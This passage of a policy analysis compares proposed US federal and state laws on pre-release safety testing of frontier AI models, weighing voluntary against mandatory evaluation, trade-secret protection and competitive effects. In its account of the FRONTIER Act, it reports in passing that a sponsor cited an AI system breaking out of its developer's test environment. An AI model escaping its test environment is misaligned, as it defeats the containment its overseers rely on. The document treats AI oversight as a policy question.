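The bill would let a developer release a model without waiting for an audit or assessment, as long as it published a transparency report by launch day. But an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The suspension order would need a written finding with its factual basis, which Anthropic did not get when the government blocked Fable 5. Breaking the bill's main duties could cost $1 million per violation,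 and each day would count as a new violation.

#### How the bill changed between June and November

The bill began as part of a wider draft in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry pushback and quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

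The July version kept the outside audits despite the pushback. It also cut the time developers would have to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A recent incident probably contributed to that change. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week.

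The July bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Other states could no longer have required audits like Illinois's.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues write that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on private verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan says they are still talking.

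### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Private verification organisations would do the testing, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Hashim and colleagues call this a "full-on licensing regime" and write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. With a statute, however, companies would at least know that they need approval.

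In September, Senator Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them at every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such a law would address the worry about rivals that do not take part, at least among companies subject to American law.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would have the government do the testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November. The text followed on 2 December as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service, so the House does not yet have a bill to vote on.

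Government evaluators would work inside developers' companies and test models before the developers used them internally or released them. This would address METR's objection that tests timed for the public launch come too late. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

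CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

The sponsors describe the draft more modestly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

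Most of the draft would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. METR estimates that models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can handle, double every 3.6 months. If that trend held, they would double five times in 18 months, and the first models to face routine government tests could handle tasks 32 times as long as models could when Congress passed the law.

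#### Where the bills stand

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

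Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but the bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### How the confidentiality objection shaped the texts

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with trade secrets by letting companies redact what they publish. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and details that would weaken public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity if published. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

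The July FRONTIER text copies this rule and adds several others. An auditor could see unredacted records, but the developer could forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Brundage et al. and Charnock et al. suggest much the same precautions for voluntary tests. The bill would also exempt the verification organisations' reports and supporting materials from FOIA once the Commerce Department had them, which would remove the doubt about whether Exemption 4 covers test results.

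The bill gives developers less freedom to redact assessment reports than their own transparency reports. They could redact an assessment only as far as "reasonably necessary", and federal or participating state officials could challenge a redaction they considered too broad. The Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it and could read the original. Nobody outside Anthropic had that power when the company removed most of METR's best evidence from the November study. Redactions would keep information from the public and rivals but not from the government, which could read the full assessment.

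### How the competition objection shaped the texts

The competition objection is most visible in the bills' thresholds for coverage. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spared smaller ones "unnecessary federal red tape". Officials could raise the July bill's thresholds but not lower them.

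Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger. Under the July text, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a frontier model but sold nothing would not count as "large", so it would not need a yearly audit. It would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. California's revenue threshold leaves a similar gap for most of its duties, because a start-up can build frontier models years before it earns much revenue.

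In the same press release, the sponsors argued for overriding state laws. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". Nick Clegg had made a similar complaint in 2024 about separate tests in every country. By December, all three proposals had either dropped the override of state laws or never included one, so companies could still face different rules in different states.

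### Audit duties that disappeared

Audit requirements have often been the first to be dropped. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced before SB 53, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed audits.

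SB 53 originally contained a weaker version, with yearly audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audit requirement in September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. TechCrunch noted at the time that technology companies had fought such audits elsewhere as too burdensome, but it did not attribute the removal to a particular company. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's AI code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The final law, SB 53, granted only a small part of this request. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the two are about equally strict.

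New York's bill also originally required a yearly independent audit, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The version they passed still banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried publicly that fines that large could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. The changes removed the ban on release, introduced the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

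The European Parliament's 2023 version of the EU AI Act would have required developers of foundation models, a category that includes frontier models, to involve independent experts in their evaluations. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" of these models through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied for lighter rules, arguing that European start-ups would otherwise fall behind American ones. The final Act made the use of outside experts optional, but the Code of Practice reintroduced outside evaluation in 2025 for companies that chose to sign it.

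Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill of its own, which it had been circulating to lawmakers before Politico published it in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Hashim's suspicion that business interests had won out over safety concerns is an inference from the text. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

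## Do the objections argue for a legal mandate or against one?

Developers' reluctance to test voluntarily is, by itself, weak evidence that dangerous models will go untested unless a law requires testing. One argument for compulsory testing relies on that reluctance, and its conclusion may still be right.

American developers are less reluctant than the argument assumes. Five have signed testing agreements with CAISI, and they now differ mainly over how much time and access evaluators get. The remedy also depends on why a company held back. If, as its spokesperson indicated, Meta delayed because details were unsettled, clearer terms might have been enough. A company that gives testing a low priority may need only a deadline, while one that fears losing business to untested rivals needs a rule that covers those rivals too.

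A developer's reluctance to allow testing also does not show that its model is dangerous. The model may be too weak to harm anyone, and a developer that agrees to testing can still release a model in which evaluators found a serious flaw. Even if every developer volunteered, a law could still be worth having, because companies and governments change their minds.

### Where a rule for everyone falls short

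The competition objection is a better argument for a mandate than for reluctance to test. A developer has less to fear from testing if its rival must test too, as the two-company game showed. But this holds only for rivals that the law can reach.

Under a mandate, foreign companies could still sell untested models outside the United States, and American developers could be at a greater disadvantage than under a voluntary agreement. A voluntary agreement lets them cut a test short when a foreign competitor is about to launch, which a mandate might not allow.

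A mandate could also cover American companies that publish their models' weights. Khan notes that duties such as incident reporting don't work well for these models, because the developer cannot see how people use them. But an American testing requirement would not stop anyone from downloading an untested foreign model.

Small firms would bear a heavier burden relative to their revenue. If preparing for tests cost every company $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audit and testing duties to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier. Whether these duties would keep start-ups out depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

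Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, proposes rules that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the company earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt most start-ups but still cover a wealthy laboratory that sells nothing.

### Secrets under a mandate

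The confidentiality objection does not clearly favour either side. Under a mandate, developers could not refuse testing, so they would lose much of their power to bargain over its terms. But Congress can offer protections that no private agreement can, such as a new exemption from freedom-of-information requests or a criminal penalty for private evaluators who leak.

Anthropic's framework shows what a developer might accept. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, including a model's architecture, cost or size. Anyone with access to a model without safeguards would need correspondingly strong security. Evaluators could otherwise publish what they liked, including criticism of the developer, and would judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. These terms restrict the company more than those METR accepted for its study of Anthropic later that year.

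So a developer worried about secrets has reason to oppose a badly written law, but also to prefer a well-written one to a memorandum.

### The case for staying voluntary

In *Kicking the Tires* (5 May 2026), Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued that the president probably has no power to compel testing. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas.

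Ball and Frazier mainly consider the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Title I covers orders that companies must accept and prioritise. Title III covers incentives, such as loan guarantees, for making critical goods. Title VII contains supporting powers, including one to gather information from companies, which the Commerce Department uses to assess the country's industrial base. They think compulsory vetting of a model fits none of these titles. They also reject the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act as a legal basis, because they think courts would be unlikely to accept the interpretations required.

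President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in 2025. The order is a weak precedent for compulsory testing by the government, because it told developers to report the results of their own safety tests. Government lawyers could reply that the Act's Title VII also allows officials to inspect a company's property, and that a model is property. That argument might fail, because, as *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes, courts have recently been sceptical when agencies broadly interpret the powers Congress has delegated to them.

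Ball and Frazier's legal argument seems sound, but it limits only the president, so Congress could still require testing by statute. The argument also doesn't rule out all presidential power over releases. Five weeks later, the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models under export-control law, which Ball and Frazier had not considered. That order stopped access but did not require a test.

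#### A window of two or three weeks

Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary arrangement instead of compulsion, in which developers would give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. CISA would then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, it could use an existing emergency fund to help governments and companies find and repair weaknesses before the launch.

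They expect developers to agree to testing out of self-interest. Their example is a company that releases a model with strong hacking abilities days before an election. Losing candidates could blame the model for tampering with the vote, and the company would struggle to dismiss the claim. A short test beforehand would make such accusations less credible. CISA would have to guard what it learned as carefully as it guards reports of software flaws, or developers would stop cooperating.

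The proposal needs no new law and takes little of a developer's time. Two or three weeks could be enough to warn defenders about a model's hacking abilities, but evaluators would probably need longer to design new tests. The proposal also does little about biological weapons, because there is no software to repair before launch. Ball and Frazier add that a voluntary framework is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one. If so, developers participate partly because Congress might act, and they would have less reason to participate if Congress lost interest.

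#### Other reasons to avoid compulsion

AI changes faster than statutes do. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. Defining a "dangerous model" could take as long, whereas CAISI and a developer can change a testing agreement as soon as both are willing.

Evaluators may also have too few people. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million, according to Bullock, but Khan expects recruitment to remain difficult because AI companies pay experts much more. If a law required a test before every major release, finished models could have to wait in a queue.

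Compulsion might also make developers less candid. A company that volunteers may tell evaluators about weaknesses it already knows of, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but if testing were mandatory it might disclose only what its lawyers said the law required. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in brief, general terms. But that framework is a public document, and nobody has measured whether developers tell evaluators less when the law makes them cooperate. American aviation has both compulsion and candour, since aircraft need government certification and pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a separate system run by NASA.

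The most serious worry is who would control a compulsory test. Officials could use it against a company they dislike, and the events of June made that danger easier to believe. Large developers could also shape the test to suit themselves. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* warned that required tests might help them thwart open-source competitors, and argued that standard tests should come from the market. Khan sees a less obvious way for them to influence the test in OpenAI's proposal that CAISI develop its methods together with the companies it measures. Whoever writes the benchmark largely decides which models count as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral.

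### The case for a mandate

Voluntary testing covers only the developers that agree to it, and only to the extent they agree. Meta still had no agreement three years after the first White House commitments. The American framework is secret, and a developer that breaks its agreement faces no known penalty. A change of president could also end the arrangement, as it ended Biden's order. A statute would be public, and repealing it would take another act of Congress.

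A statute can also restrain officials. Bullock argued in July that the block on Anthropic's models was reason enough for Congress to legislate, whether or not the block was justified. The government had been caught by surprise and had improvised with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic got no due process. So some people who distrust the government's conduct in June may have more to gain from a law than from the status quo.

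Bullock also argues that the government's limited capacity is a reason to start now. If AI becomes a grave security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to regulate it, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in days or months. This is a persuasive case for funding CAISI and giving it permanent duties, but a weaker one for making every release wait on CAISI before the center has the staff.

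#### Who has asked for binding rules?

Some developers want a mandate. OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his voluntary order, OpenAI asked Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models. Eight days later, Dario Amodei wrote that Trump's order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had supported state transparency laws, but that AI was now advancing too quickly for transparency to be enough.

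Rep. Sara Jacobs made the case for a law more bluntly on 19 November, when her office announced the outline for the SAFE AI Act. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said. She wanted a law under which Americans' safety would never depend on a company's promise.

Support also comes from people who usually prefer light regulation. In late July, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball also works, praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving the rest alone. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation under federal law would build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles". Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected these endorsements in *What They're Saying* to promote the bill, so they don't show the balance of opinion. AVERI, one of the groups quoted there, could gain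 work from a law that requires audits.

The developers' requests are good evidence that they can tolerate compulsory tests, but weaker evidence that such tests are good policy, because OpenAI and Anthropic already submit to testing and a mandate would mostly add to their rivals' burden. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

The two companies also want different laws, and Anthropic's position seems to have shifted. In June it wanted a way to block or deter dangerous models. Hashim reports that under the draft bill that leaked in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group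 Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) drew attention to the draft's high threshold for blocking a model. But the July FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk with the same figures, so Anthropic's draft is weaker mainly because of its court procedure, not its threshold.

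### Designs between a promise and a licence

Congress does not have to choose between leaving testing voluntary and requiring approval for every release. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Effect on the competition objection | Effect on the confidentiality objection |
|---|---|---|
| The government buys only tested models | Testing wins customers, but a rival with no government business can skip it | Small, since a developer can give up the sales |
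| Developers that test get some protection in lawsuits | Testing brings a benefit that untested rivals lack | Small, since taking part stays voluntary |
| Every developer must hire an accredited private auditor | Rivals face the same duty, but may look for an easy auditor | The government learns less, but private firms hold more secrets |
| Every developer must submit to a government test that cannot block release | Domestic rivals all wait, for a limited time | Disclosure is compulsory, so the statute has to protect it |
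| Every developer needs approval before release | Domestic rivals all wait, but nobody knows for how long | As above, and officials can ask for more because the developer needs their approval |

OpenAI proposed that federal agencies ban unevaluated frontier systems from their devices and stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. The purchasing rule would also give software companies a reason to use tested models in anything they sell to the government. FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them, is a precedent. But a purchasing rule would not by itself make testing happen earlier, because a developer could release a model to the public first and have it tested later.

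A law could protect developers in lawsuits by treating a completed test as evidence of reasonable care, or by giving them immunity. OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose immunity. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic wrote that compliance should not create immunity or even a presumption against liability. Their opposition deserves some weight because they would have been among the main beneficiaries.

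Bullock expects a race to the bottom if developers choose and pay their own private auditors, because auditors would compete to cause the least trouble. Illinois's audit law leaves this problem largely unsolved, since it gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. In its framework, Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, having agencies rate them, and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Khan questions the need for private auditors at all, because they make sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, and America has only about five frontier developers. That is a fair point, although private auditors would be harder for a White House to control.

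OpenAI's proposal would require developers of the most capable models to submit them to CAISI for testing. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also warns that publishing a finding, or suing afterwards, would not undo a catastrophe.

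Anthropic's June framework describes a narrower power over model releases than the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI draft does. An agency could fine a developer or stop its next releases only on listed grounds, and the developer could appeal quickly to a court. One ground is that the evaluator had too little time or access. Unlike a duty only to submit models for testing, that ground would discourage developers from competing over how little testing they accept.

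### One launch under each design

Suppose developer A finishes a strong model on day 0, and its American rival B finishes an equally strong one on day 14. F, a foreign company that the law would not cover, will publish the weights of a similar model on day 180. A test takes 30 days and starts when the model is finished. In the first three rows, B is free to skip the test and does so, while A tests before release.

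| Design | A releases | B releases | A's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Day 30 | Day 14 | 16 days behind B |
| Purchase condition | Day 30 | Day 14 | 16 days behind B, but the only one of the two selling to the government |
| Protection in lawsuits | Day 30 | Day 14 | 16 days behind B, but safer in court |
| Private auditors, and B finds one that takes 7 days | Day 30 | Day 21 | 9 days behind B |
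| Duty to submit | Day 30 | Day 44 | 14 days ahead of B |
| Approval before release | Day 30 | Day 44 | 14 days ahead of B, if A passes |

Only the last two designs preserve A's lead. Under the purchase condition and the legal protection, A still falls behind but is compensated, which may or may not be enough.

These dates assume that the evaluator can test both models at once. If it has only one team, it can't start on B's model until day 30. Under a duty to submit, with a 30-day deadline, B could still release on day 44, after only 14 days of testing. Under an approval rule, B would wait until day 60, and A's lead would grow from 14 days to 30 just because A was first in the queue.

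No American rule can make F wait, so A's lead over F falls from 180 days to 150 whenever A waits until day 30. That loss is tolerable. But if F were only 20 days behind, A would launch 10 days after it, and anyone could already have downloaded a similar untested model. Holding A back would then prevent little harm, so Congress could let officials shorten the test in such cases.

The last two designs differ most when the test finds a flaw. Suppose the evaluator reports a serious flaw in A's model on day 30, and a repair takes 20 days. Under a duty to submit, A can release the flawed model at once and stay 14 days ahead of B, or repair it and launch six days after B. Competition still gives A a reason to release the flawed model, even though both companies had to test. An approval rule would stop that release, but if the evaluator is wrong about the flaw, A loses its lead with no gain in safety.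 The best compromise is probably a duty to submit with a firm deadline, plus a power to block releases only for the most serious risks, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.
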